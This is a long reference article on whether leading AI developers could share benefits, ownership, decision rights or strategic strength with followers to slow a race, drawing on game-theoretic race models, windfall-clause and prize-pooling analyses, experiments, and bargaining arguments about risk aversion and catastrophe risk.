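# Sharing Power with Second Movers in AI Development: When Such Arrangements Could Hold

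## Leaders, followers and the kinds of power they could share

A power-sharing arrangement in AI development is an agreement or pledge that gives developers who are behind a lasting share of the benefits, technology, ownership, control or strategic strength that advanced AI brings. The leader, or first mover, is the company or state furthest ahead. A follower, also called a second mover or laggard, is a company or state that is behind but could still compete. The arrangement is meant to slow a race, in which each party would develop AI more slowly if it could be sure the others would too.

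In a race, each party speeds up because it fears the others. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, who put the American lead over China at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". An official in Beijing could reason the same way about catching up. The parties compete for the prize, which is whatever the winner gets and the others do not. They all bear the catastrophe risk, which is the chance of a disaster, such as loss of control over AI, that harms every party no matter who causes it. Haste adds to this risk because it leaves less time for safety work. A race can therefore be negative-sum, meaning that the parties together may lose more from the added risk than the winner gains by coming first.

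### Two dilemmas

Whether the parties can avoid a race depends on how the danger compares with the prize. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for the American policy research organisation RAND, compares them in a model of two equal countries. Exactly one country will develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can substitute for human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. The winner receives A and the other receives B, so the prize is A − B. Each country chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to hold back or to race at the expense of safety. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If only one races, the other's chance falls to x, which is less than one half. If either races, both lose c, which represents the catastrophe risk.

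Suppose that A is 10, B is 2 and x is one quarter. With a small shared cost, c = 1, the expected payoffs are as follows, Country 1's first:

| | Country 2 holds back | Country 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 holds back** | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| **Country 1 races** | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever Country 2 does, Country 1 does better by racing. It gets 7 instead of 6 if Country 2 holds back, and 5 instead of 3 if Country 2 races. Country 2 faces the same choice, so both race and each gets 5, when each could have had 6 if both had held back. Trust doesn't solve the problem, because each country would race even if it were certain that the other would not.

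With a larger shared cost, c = 5, the payoffs become:

| | Country 2 holds back | Country 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 holds back** | 6, 6 | −1, 3 |
| **Country 1 races** | 3, −1 | 1, 1 |

This is a trust dilemma, known in the RAND model as a coordination game. If the other party races, racing still gives the better payoff (1 against −1), but if the other holds back, holding back is now better (6 against 3). Each party therefore races only if it doubts that the other will hold back.

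The game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a trust dilemma when c exceeds (0.5 − x)(A − B), the expected gain from racing against a country that holds back, which is 2 here. In this model, a race that costs more than the prize is therefore always a trust dilemma. Each country bears the cost c, so if the total cost, 2c, exceeds A − B, then c must exceed (0.5 − x)(A − B). This result assumes that a single racer creates the whole danger. If a second racer adds to it, a possibility that Abraham and colleagues leave to later work, a race can cost more than the prize and still be a prisoner's dilemma.

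*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence (AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks) is a trust dilemma. It starts from the premises of people who want to race: that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and know this. Others use the wider term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on everyone else.

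Katzke and Futerman derive three dangers from these premises. First, a nuclear-armed rival that sees such an advantage coming has reason to attack the data centres and chip plants before the work is complete, or to steal the results. Second, an advantage that sudden requires capabilities to grow very fast, which is when methods of control are most likely to fall behind. A system able to defeat any army would threaten its own makers if they lost control of it. Third, whoever commands the system would also hold decisive power at home, which endangers the democracy that an American project would claim to defend. On this view c is very large, and mutual restraint is better than even a race that one expects to win.

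Verification also needs to provide less certainty in a trust dilemma. In the RAND model, a country does better to hold back if it thinks the probability that the other will hold back is above (0.5 − x)(A − B)/c, which is two thirds when c is 3 and two fifths when c is 5. Katzke and Futerman likewise argue that the worse the race, the less certainty each side needs. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman hold that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance can also expose secrets that a state needs for its security. Katzke and Futerman reply that a superintelligence project would mostly avoid this problem, because it would need enormous data centres that satellites can see and that a state can keep separate from its other uses of AI. They concede that training spread over many sites, or much more efficient algorithms, would weaken this argument.

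The argument holds only among states that are similarly convinced of the danger, and even a worried state may race if it doubts that its rival will stop. In Katzke and Futerman's example, a government on the verge of superintelligence goes ahead because it sees a 10 percent risk of losing control of it but a 20 percent risk that China will build it if the government stops. They also doubt that any realistic commitment between states could change the payoffs when survival is at stake, so they rely on verification, which leaves the payoffs as they are. Power sharing, by contrast, is an attempt to change the payoffs by raising B.

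Both tables treat the countries as equals, but a leader and a follower differ in capability. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, models this gap. It assumes that a racing state runs a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, and it allows the harm from catastrophe to exceed the value of winning. If that harm is great enough, both states pause. If it is small, both race, especially when their capabilities are close. In between, the result may be a trust dilemma or what the paper calls subversion, in which the leader pauses and the follower races because it sees a chance to overtake. Under subversion, only the follower still needs a reason to pause, and a share of the prize could be that reason. The model gives thresholds but does not measure where the United States and China stand, though Roussel and colleagues judge that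 there is currently limited room for a mutual pause.

### Who leads and who follows in late 2026

The leading state is the United States and the main follower is China. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American companies at the frontier against a changing group of dozens of strong Chinese developers. The research institute Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of capability. Every model at the frontier of that index since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by four to fourteen months, with an average of seven.

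The newest estimates are close to that average. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that researches careers and AI risk, gives six and a half months, and ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives six to seven. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) says the gap may grow to as much as nine months, citing American export controls, China's still maturing chips and a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

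The two countries look almost level on test scores. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford University's AI Index put the difference between their best models at 2.7 percent. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published by the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3 percent. Such a small gap in scores is compatible with a lag of several months, since a few points on a test may take half a year to make up. The lag matters more in a race, because it indicates how long a leader could slow down before a follower caught up.

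A second divide is between closed models, which their developers keep on their own servers, and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The best open-weight models have lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI's index. This gap overlaps with the national one because most Chinese developers release their best models openly, but the two averages cover different periods, so they cannot be compared directly.

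The gap in computing power is far larger. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China. In 2025, Anthropic alone spent over ten times more on computing than the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

Chinese developers stay close to the leaders with far fewer resources, and this bears on their outside option, meaning what they can expect if there is no deal. ChinaTalk compares them to a cyclist riding in the leader's slipstream, because they learn from American models, reuse methods that American companies have already shown to work, and obtain American chips. It estimates that without this help China would be some thirteen to fourteen months behind. If that is right, followers already share informally in the leader's technology, but no one has promised them this access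 and the leader can partly cut it off.

The leading companies Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all backed some form of slowdown, but neither the Trump administration nor Beijing seems willing to accept one, according to El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), a Spanish version of a Bloomberg Businessweek analysis.

### Five things a leader can share

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest existing classification of what can be shared, sorted by its place in the production of AI. The first category is resources for development, such as data, computing power, talent and knowledge of training methods. The second is access to finished systems, through applications, programming interfaces or open models. The third is financial proceeds, shared for instance through cash transfers or equity in AI companies.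 The paper identifies three motives for sharing, which are economic growth in poorer countries, technological self-determination, and geopolitical aims, including rewarding compliance with safety rules.

They also name five obstacles. Markets may spread the benefits anyway; the interests of key actors may conflict; wider access may give more actors dangerous capabilities or intensify competition; leading states may refuse to give up valuable assets; and a powerful state may use the benefits to coerce those who come to depend on them.

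Between rivals the threat of coercion weighs most. A follower has to ask what it would still hold if the leader broke its word, and for that question a different division is more useful:

| What the leader shares | Can the leader withdraw it? | Can the follower use it to resist a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| Income | Future payments, yes; past payments, no | Only through what it has already bought with the money |
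| Access to technology | Hosted service, at once; downloaded copies, no | With copies, for a while; with a hosted service, no |
| Ownership | Yes, if its government or courts allow it | Only where the leader obeys the courts |
| Decision rights | Yes, by ignoring them, if it controls the machines | Only if the leader cannot operate without the follower's consent |
| Strategic strength | Only by force or sabotage | Yes, if there is enough of it |

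The breach that a follower fears most is a breakout, an open or secret attempt to pull decisively ahead in violation of an agreement. The response window is the time a party has to act on another's breakout before it becomes decisive. Money does little good in so short a time unless the follower has already spent it on things like data centres and engineers. Money spent on pensions doesn't help it respond, and cash can't buy advanced chips if the leader's government forbids their sale. A large payment at the start is therefore worth more to a wary follower than the same sum spread over decades.

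Access through a programming interface can leave the follower weaker than before. Its businesses and public services come to rely on a system the leader can switch off, and its own developers may lose customers to that system. A follower that downloads a copy can keep using it, but the copy becomes outdated, and in a breakout the leader builds something newer.

Ownership adds a legal claim to income, and often a vote. Its value depends on whether an authority over both parties can enforce these rights. A company that owns shares in a rival has reasonable protection if both are under the same courts, but a foreign state with the same shares depends on the leader's government, which may itself be the party that broke the agreement.

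Decision rights include votes, board seats and vetoes over training or deployment. Most are rules about what the leader may do, which a leader with sole control of the data centres can ignore. They can still help in a crisis, because a follower with a seat inside the project is likely to learn of a breakout sooner and so have more time left to respond.

Strategic strength means computing power, chip supply, skilled people and the military capacity to deter, all held where the leader cannot reach them. It is the only kind of shared power that does not depend on the leader's continued goodwill. But if the leader has 16 times the follower's computing power, a modest transfer would leave the follower with little ability to counter a breakout. The data centres that let a follower resist a breach would also let it attempt a breakout of its own.

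A follower would like both a credible commitment from the leader and a self-enforcing agreement. A credible commitment is a promise that the promiser will still have reason to keep, or no choice but to keep, when the time comes. An agreement is self-enforcing if each party keeps it because breaking it would leave that party worse off, even with no higher authority to compel it. Companies can sometimes rely on courts to enforce their agreements, but great powers have no such authority above them, so an agreement between them that isn't self-enforcing will last only as long as the leader wishes. The reasons those wishes may change belong to the commitment problem, which is a separate subject.

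### Aid, buyouts, arms control and cartels

Aid goes to those who need it, whether or not they could compete. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) argues that everyone is morally entitled to benefit materially from advanced technology, and keeps this entitlement separate from any right to a say in how the technology is governed. A power-sharing arrangement serves a narrower group, the parties who could otherwise race, but may give them more. A country with no prospect of building frontier AI may have a stronger moral claim to benefit, yet play no part in slowing the race.

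A buyout ends the rivalry by having the follower give up its capacity to develop AI on its own, in exchange for a payment or, for its owners, shares in the leader. The follower then has no way to respond if the leader breaks the agreement, and it has no stake in what follows unless its owners kept their shares. In a power-sharing arrangement, the follower remains a separate party whose consent has some value.

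Arms control limits what the parties may do but doesn't transfer anything between them. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines one version, a ceiling on the computing power that signatories may use to train an AI, and recommends letting states withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. A ceiling can survive such a clause because the others are free to respond if one state leaves. But a promise to share future gains would not hold, since the leader could benefit from the follower's restraint for years and cancel before the gains arrive. The two arrangements can be combined by offering the share as a reward for accepting the ceiling.

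A cartel is harder to distinguish from a power-sharing arrangement. Cartel members agree to limit output so that prices rise, at their customers' expense. Companies that agree to develop AI more slowly and divide the proceeds would also be limiting output. But the gain from sharing power comes from a lower risk of catastrophe, which benefits outsiders too. One contract could both reduce that risk and raise prices, so its stated purpose is weak evidence. Better evidence is whether the companies restrict only dangerous development or also fix prices and divide customers among themselves.

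### Three hard cases

If a leading company pledges to donate a large part of any extraordinary profits to the world's poor, the pledge is aid rather than power sharing. It doesn't change the follower's calculation, because B is no larger and the follower would still keep all of A if it came first. The pledge does more if both competitors make it. In the first table above, if each promised away half its winnings, A would fall from 10 to 5 and the expected gain from racing would fall from 2 to 0.75. That is less than the shared cost of 1, so the prisoner's dilemma would become a trust dilemma. But these pledges shrink the prize without sharing it between the competitors. They also affect only money, and for states the prize is largely security. A profit pledge becomes power sharing when it names followers among the recipients, but they still receive only income, which the leader can stop paying.

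A developer that releases a model for free cannot take it back, whereas most promises can be withdrawn. But the power it shares this way does not last, because whoever downloads the model gets this year's technology and no claim on next year's. The release also commits no one to slowing down, and it may even speed up the race, as Dennis and colleagues warn of wider access in general. At present, much of the sharing comes from followers, since most Chinese developers release their best models and the leading American systems are closed. A release would count as power sharing if a leader committed to keep releasing its models, within a fixed delay, for as long as the followers held back.

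Several treaty proposals that Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) review in *International Agreements on AI Safety* would allow development above a certain threshold only in a single international institution. An equal vote in such a joint laboratory is a real decision right, so it meets the definition, but its value depends on where the building and the machines are. If they are on the leader's territory, the leader can take them over, and followers that closed their own projects to join will have given up strategic strength in exchange for a vote. The vote is worth much more in an arrangement that Finke mentions, in which the signatories hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure and each can halt development by withholding its own. A follower with such a key can stop a breakout on the shared machines, but not on machines the leader has built in secret.

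## How sharing the prize slows a race

If the loser also gets a share of the prize, winning matters less, so developers have less reason to cut corners on safety. Formal models of AI races show how much this can improve safety, and under what conditions.

### Enmity and the winner's safety

Much later work extends the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. Otherwise, a disaster hits every team. A team receives 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if another team wins safely, and 0 if there is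 a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues call e "enmity", meaning how much a team minds a rival's win. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. In terms of the two-country game above, A is 1 and B is 1 − e, so enmity is the size of the prize.

Suppose that the teams know one another's capabilities and that the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level S, the follower can overtake only by dropping its own safety below S − Δ. Overtaking would give the follower at most S − Δ, while letting the leader win gives it (1 − e)S. The follower therefore stays behind as long as S is no greater than Δ/e. A leader that took more precautions than this would tempt the follower to overtake, so the winner's safety level is:

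Δ/e if Δ is less than e, and 1 otherwise.

With a lead of 0.3, the chance of disaster is 70 percent when enmity is 1, 40 percent when it is 0.5, and zero when it is 0.3 or less. Because leads vary, Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk when capabilities are random. For two teams with capabilities between 0 and 2, that risk is 42 percent at an enmity of 1 and 23 percent at 0.5.

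Sharing the prize works like lowering enmity (e). A follower that will receive something if the leader wins has less to gain by overtaking, so the leader can take more precautions. Armstrong and colleagues list sharing technologies and merging into joint projects among the ways to reduce enmity. But sharing adds no safety when the leader's lead already exceeds e, because that leader is already completely safe. It also adds little when the teams are almost level, unless the sharing is nearly complete. With a lead of 0.05, halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 raises the winner's safety only from 5 to 10 percent.

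### Giving part of the prize away

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to this model a pledge by every competitor to donate a fraction τ of the prize to good causes if it wins. The paper uses "donation enmity", written here as d, to measure how much a firm minds the money going to those causes. If d is 0.4, the firm values a donated dollar at 60 cents. The pledge multiplies the enmity between firms by (1 − τ)/(1 − τd), which is less than one, so the winner takes more precautions.

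With a lead of 0.3, an enmity of 0.5 and a donation enmity of 0.4, the winner's safety level is 0.6 without a pledge. A pledge of about 53 percent lowers the effective enmity to 0.3, which is enough for complete safety. The winner's expected payoff rises from 0.6 to 0.79 because the winner trades a 60 percent chance of the whole prize for a guaranteed smaller one. Bova and colleagues find that, whenever a pledge can benefit the leader, the leader does best with the smallest pledge that ensures complete safety.

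Firms can gain from pledging to share the prize even if they sign before they know who is ahead. With two firms and an enmity of 0.5, Bova and colleagues calculate that pledging the entire prize is better than pledging nothing as long as donation enmity is no higher than about 0.4. Firms gain more from a pledge when the race is more dangerous, so additional rivals or greater enmity make them more willing to sign. However, a leader far enough ahead to be safe without a pledge would give money away for nothing. The model also assumes that the winner honors the pledge, which is a separate problem.

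Paying the rival directly would cost the leader less than donating to good causes, because the payment goes to the firm whose decision it has to change. If each firm values money in its rival's hands at half its own, as an enmity of 0.5 implies, the leader in this example needs to hand over about 24 percent of the prize to reach complete safety, and its expected payoff is 0.88. Bova and colleagues model only donations, so these figures come from extending their accounting to direct payments.

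### What rivals know about one another

Some forms of sharing, such as a joint laboratory, also reveal how capable each party is. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If teams know their own capability, learning their rivals' as well raises the risk when enmity is high but can reduce it when enmity is low.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) drops the assumption that the highest score always wins. In its model, a small lead improves the odds of winning by an amount that depends on the "decisiveness" of the race. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting safety slightly then raises the chance of winning by more. States cut safety sharply when they learn that their capabilities are close, and compete less when they learn that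 they are far apart. Overall, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge except when decisiveness is high.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal, and the United States, believing itself far behind, built missiles as fast as it could. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had only four. The space race shows the opposite danger. When the launch of Sputnik in 1957 revealed how close the rivals were, the United States put speed first in its satellite programme, which had been a low priority. These cases fit the model but don't test it, because the researchers chose them as illustrations.

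These results suggest that it is safer to agree on shares before revealing capabilities, since disclosure is less dangerous once enmity is low. However, Bova and colleagues find that firms are often more willing to sign a pledge after they know who leads.

### The racing hurdle

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models how fast competing AI labs move through a dangerous takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. It devotes 5 percent to safety research and uses the rest to serve customers. A slower lab reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge but is exposed to danger for more months. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of every lab.

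If there is no catastrophe, the N labs compete for a commercial prize Π, and each also keeps a business worth B whether or not it wins. The parameter κ (kappa) sets how much each month of lead improves a lab's odds of winning. At Gan's value of 0.075, a lab one year ahead of both its rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning. The prize's share of the industry's total value is π = Π/(Π + NB).

Now suppose that one lab considers delaying by a month:

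- The delay costs the lab r, the monthly discount rate, because its earnings arrive later.
- It also costs the lab some chance of winning. When the labs are level, this loss is worth κ(N − 1)π/N of its payoff.
- In return, the delay reduces the cumulative hazard, which is the danger added up over the whole period. A lab that slows alone removes only one Nth of the hazard that all the labs would remove by slowing together.

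The lab accepts the delay if the benefit covers both costs. Multiplying through by N gives the smallest reduction in hazard, from a month's delay by all the labs, at which each would choose to wait. Gan calls it the racing hurdle:

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

If a common rule sets one pace for every lab to maximise their joint value, the hurdle is only r. No lab loses ground to another, and the rule accounts for the whole hazard.

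In the baseline, N is 3, r is 0.25 percent a month, κ is 0.075 and π is 0.50. The Nr term adds 0.75 percent to the hurdle and the contest adds 7.5 percent. The total is about 8.3 percent a month, 33 times the hurdle under a common rule. The labs spend half their computing power on capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75 percent probability of catastrophe.

### Pooling the prize

Gan does not model a pact to share the prize, so applying the hurdle to one is this reference's own interpretation. Suppose the labs pool a fraction s of the prize and split it equally. Each lab receives sΠ/N whoever wins, which works like an addition to B, and the labs compete only for the remaining (1 − s)Π. The industry's total value stays the same, so π becomes (1 − s)π.

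| | π | Hurdle, % a month | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing pooled | 0.50 | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Half pooled | 0.25 | 4.5 | 8.4% | 29 months | 48.7% |
| All pooled | 0 | 0.75 | 0.33% | 55 months | about 12% |
| Common rule | – | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 months | about 6% |

The outcomes in the two middle rows are Gan's own results for other cases with the same hurdles, one with a smaller prize and one where speed doesn't affect who wins.

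Pooling the first half of the prize lowers the risk by 26 percentage points and pooling the second half lowers it by 37, so pooling a small share does relatively little. Still, pooling half the prize compares well with a large increase in safety work. When Gan raises every lab's spending on safety from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power, the risk falls only to 54 percent, because the labs respond by racing faster.

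The split must also not depend on speed. If each lab's share of the pool rose with its lead, in proportion to its chance of winning, its expected payoff would be the same as in the original contest, and the hurdle would not fall.

Some risk remains even when the labs share the whole prize, because each still counts only part of the hazard. A lab that slows down bears the full cost of its own delay but has no reason to count the protection its added safety gives the other two labs, so its hurdle is Nr when it should be r. In the model, the labs could remove this gap by pooling their entire value, including their separate businesses, which would be economically close to a merger. Each lab would then bear one third of every cost and receive one third of every benefit.

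The result is weaker if AI is less dangerous. When Gan refits the model to a 25 percent probability of catastrophe at full speed, the racing hurdle is only 1.7 percent a month, and Nr makes up almost half of it. Pooling the whole prize would then lower the risk from 25 to about 10 percent, while a common rule would lower it to just under 4 percent. Pooling would therefore close 69 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule, compared with 91 percent in the baseline.

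All these inputs are illustrative. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the size of the prize is an assumption. Gan then chose κ so that the labs would spend half their computing power on capability research. This choice attributes to the contest whatever speed the other forces can't explain, so the model isn't independent evidence that the contest causes racing. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 percent, the other forces explain all of the speed, and sharing the prize would do little. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers report median estimates of 5 to 10 percent, but argues that these are general estimates and that the probability for a full-speed takeoff should be higher.

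### Open publication and restraint by one lab

Gan finds that if every lab published its capability findings immediately, labs would slow to the pace of the common rule. No lab could then get ahead. Each lab's work would advance a shared frontier, so with N labs, each would get only 1/N of the usual gain in speed from its own effort, the same share of the hazard that it takes into account. In practice, labs publish late and keep some research private, which restores part of the reason to race, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

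Restraint by one lab achieves much less than a rule that binds all three. If one lab slows to the common rule's pace, the others cut the share of their computing power used for research from 50 to 35 percent. The risk falls to 57 percent, and that drop is 27 percent of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound everyone. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model with a more hopeful result, in which one firm's credible commitment to caution leads its competitors to slow down and can leave them all better off.

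In Gan's model, how rivals respond when one lab holds back slightly depends on the size of the prize. They slow down if Π/B is greater than N(N − 2), which is 3 for three labs, and speed up if it is smaller. The baseline is exactly at this threshold. Pooling half the prize would reduce the ratio to 1, so if one lab held back slightly, its rivals would speed up a little. Sharing part of the prize slows the race as a whole, but it may make further restraint by a single lab less useful.

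### Experiments

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play an AI race online in pairs. In each round, players chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. The player in front won a prize of 100 units, but each unsafe choice made it more likely that a winner would lose everything. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

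The results didn't support the hypotheses the researchers had registered in advance. Players were no safer when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. In analyses the researchers added later, the opponent's previous move did predict unsafe choices. For a player who was level and had just played safe, an unsafe move by the opponent raised the odds of an unsafe reply by 80 to 90 percent. Players who were behind also seemed to take more risks, but the evidence is weaker because the main effect of position was statistically significant in one version of the analysis but not in another.

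If falling behind does make people reckless, a guaranteed share of the prize might make them more careful. This experiment can't show whether it would, because everyone played under the same rule, which split the prize only if players tied, as in the earlier race model of *To regulate or not* (2019). The risk was also private, since a setback took away the winner's own earnings but didn't harm its opponent.

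In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) gave the same game to seven language models, in races of two to five players. They kept the prize rule and found no common strategy. They also found that a model could recall the rules well and still lose track of the race, so its choices are poor evidence of how developers would behave.

Economists have tested different ways of splitting a prize, but in contests unrelated to AI. Cason, Masters and Sheremeta (2020), in *Winner-take-all and proportional-prize contests*, compared a prize for the best performer, a lottery in which better performance improves the odds, and a prize divided in proportion to performance. Participants made the most effort when the best performer took everything. An earlier version under the same title (Sheremeta, Masters and Cason, 2012) reports that the lottery drew more effort than the proportional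 prize and left participants with lower and more unequal payoffs, although theory predicts the same effort in both. This is some reason to think that even a proportional split could slow a race slightly, contrary to the calculation above. A Purdue University dissertation, *Essays on experimental investigation of lottery contests*, found that one grand prize drew more effort than several smaller ones, and that equal prizes drew less effort than unequal ones.

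Effort represents speed in these games, and none of them includes a disaster that harms everyone. Fernández Domingos and Han cite tournament experiments that are more relevant to safety, in which people took greater risks when the contest was closer to winner-take-all.

In one experiment, however, sharing the prize increased competition. Cason, Masters and Sheremeta (2010), in *Entry into Winner-Take-All and Proportional-Prize Contests*, let people decide whether to compete. Dividing the prize by achievement attracted more entrants and produced more total achievement than giving it all to the winner, because weaker competitors were less discouraged. A share that grows with progress could likewise keep a follower from giving up on the AI race.

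## Why a leader might prefer a share to a gamble

The leader gives up the most by sharing the prize, because it is the most likely to win it. But a leader still in the race has only a chance of winning, and it may value a guaranteed share more than that chance.

The political scientist James Fearon (1995) gives the general argument in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. Two parties are dividing $100. Either can choose to fight, which costs each $20 and gives each an even chance of taking everything. Fighting is therefore worth $30 on average to each, and both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. Fearon calls these splits the bargaining range. The range exists because fighting is costly. It widens if the parties are risk-averse, meaning they prefer a sure amount to a gamble with the same average, and then it exists even if fighting costs nothing.

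In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that the United States and China would each value a guaranteed 20 percent of power and resources after superintelligence more than a 20 percent chance of controlling everything. The full argument for sharing has three premises: each side values extra resources less the more it has, the two sides are unsure who will win but agree on the odds, and a deal spares both the losses a race would bring.

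### What a chance of winning is worth

*Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, puts numbers on the first two premises. In its example, the United States and China each control 10 units of resources. Without a deal, one of them will gain a decisive strategic advantage and control 10,000 units, while the other falls to 1. Each values resources by their logarithm, so growing from 10 units to 100 is worth as much as growing from 1,000 to 10,000. Having 10,000 units is therefore worth 4, and having 1 unit is worth 0. At even odds, the race has an expected value of 2, the same as a guaranteed 100 units, whereas an equal split would give each side 5,000.

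A party whose chance of winning is p expects a value of 4p from the race. It will therefore accept any guaranteed amount above 10,000^p:

| Leader's chance of winning | Leader's minimum, units | Follower's minimum, units | Left to divide, % of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 98 |
| 70% | 631 | 16 | 94 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 60 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 37 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 9 |

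Even a leader with a 90 percent chance of winning would settle for 40 percent of the total. Both sides would prefer an equal split to the gamble as long as neither has more than about a 92 percent chance of winning.

The last column also gives the share of all resources that the parties could waste under a deal and still prefer it to the race. Some waste is likely if they remain rivals. Commenting on *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (Forethought, 2026), the paper's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, OscarD warned that two lasting powers might fight, threaten each other or compete destructively for resources in space. At even odds the parties would still prefer the deal despite almost any such loss, but at 99 percent they could tolerate very little.

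The gain also depends on the winner taking nearly everything. If the winner got 6,000 units and the loser 4,000, a race at even odds would be worth about 4,900 guaranteed units to each side. A deal that gave each side that much would leave only 2 percent of the total to divide. Whether AI could bring a decisive advantage is disputed. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report the worry that AI could neutralise a rival's nuclear deterrent by finding its submarines and mobile missile launchers. They also note that Fearon expects countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

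### A leader that doesn't mind risk

A leader may have reason to share even if it values every unit of the prize equally, because a deal can lower the risk of catastrophe. Suppose the leader has a 70 percent chance of winning, and the risk of a catastrophe that leaves both sides with nothing is 30 percent in a race and 10 percent under a deal. If the leader races, it can expect 0.7 × 0.7, or 49 percent of the prize. Under a deal, it would have a 90 percent chance of receiving its share, so it needs a share of at least 0.49/0.9, or 54 percent. By the same calculation, the follower needs at least 23 percent, which leaves 22 percent to divide.

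If the catastrophe risk is r in a race and d under a deal, the part left to divide is:

(r − d)/(1 − d)

The odds of winning don't appear in this formula because when the leader's chance rises, the minimum share it would accept rises by as much as the follower's falls. A leader with a 99 percent chance would need 77 percent of the prize, and 22 percent would still be left after the follower received its own minimum. Avoiding catastrophe can therefore justify a deal with a follower that has almost no chance of winning, as long as the follower makes the race more dangerous. A follower far enough behind may not add any danger, in which case r and d are equal and a deal adds nothing.

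This depends on how dangerous the parties think a race is. In survey data that Roussel and colleagues cite, between 38 and 51 percent of more than 2,700 AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of a disaster on this scale. The parties needn't agree about the risk, however. If the leader in the example thought the risk was 0.1 with or without a deal, it would demand at least 70 percent. If the follower still thought the risk in a race was 0.3, it would accept as little as 23 percent, leaving 7 percent to divide.

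Risk aversion and fear of catastrophe reinforce each other. Suppose the parties in Forethought's example also face these catastrophe risks, and that a catastrophe is as bad for each of them as losing. A leader with a 99 percent chance of beating its rival would then accept about 1,200 units, or 12 percent of the total, instead of the 91 percent it demanded before, because it would still have a 30 percent chance of losing everything to a catastrophe.

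*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues for a similar conclusion, that a race is in no one's interest, not even the likely winner's. It accepts that racing may make sense against an opponent that is certain to race, but argues that such certainty is implausible, partly because deterrence and offers of cooperation can change the opponent's behavior.

### Do rivals value power this way?

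Forethought assumes logarithmic utility without measuring it. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2018), the engineer Eric Drexler imagines a thousandfold increase in resources. His argument suggests that if AI makes the world vastly richer, the parties will care less about the size of their shares. "Paretotopian" comes from "Pareto-preferred", which describes a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off.

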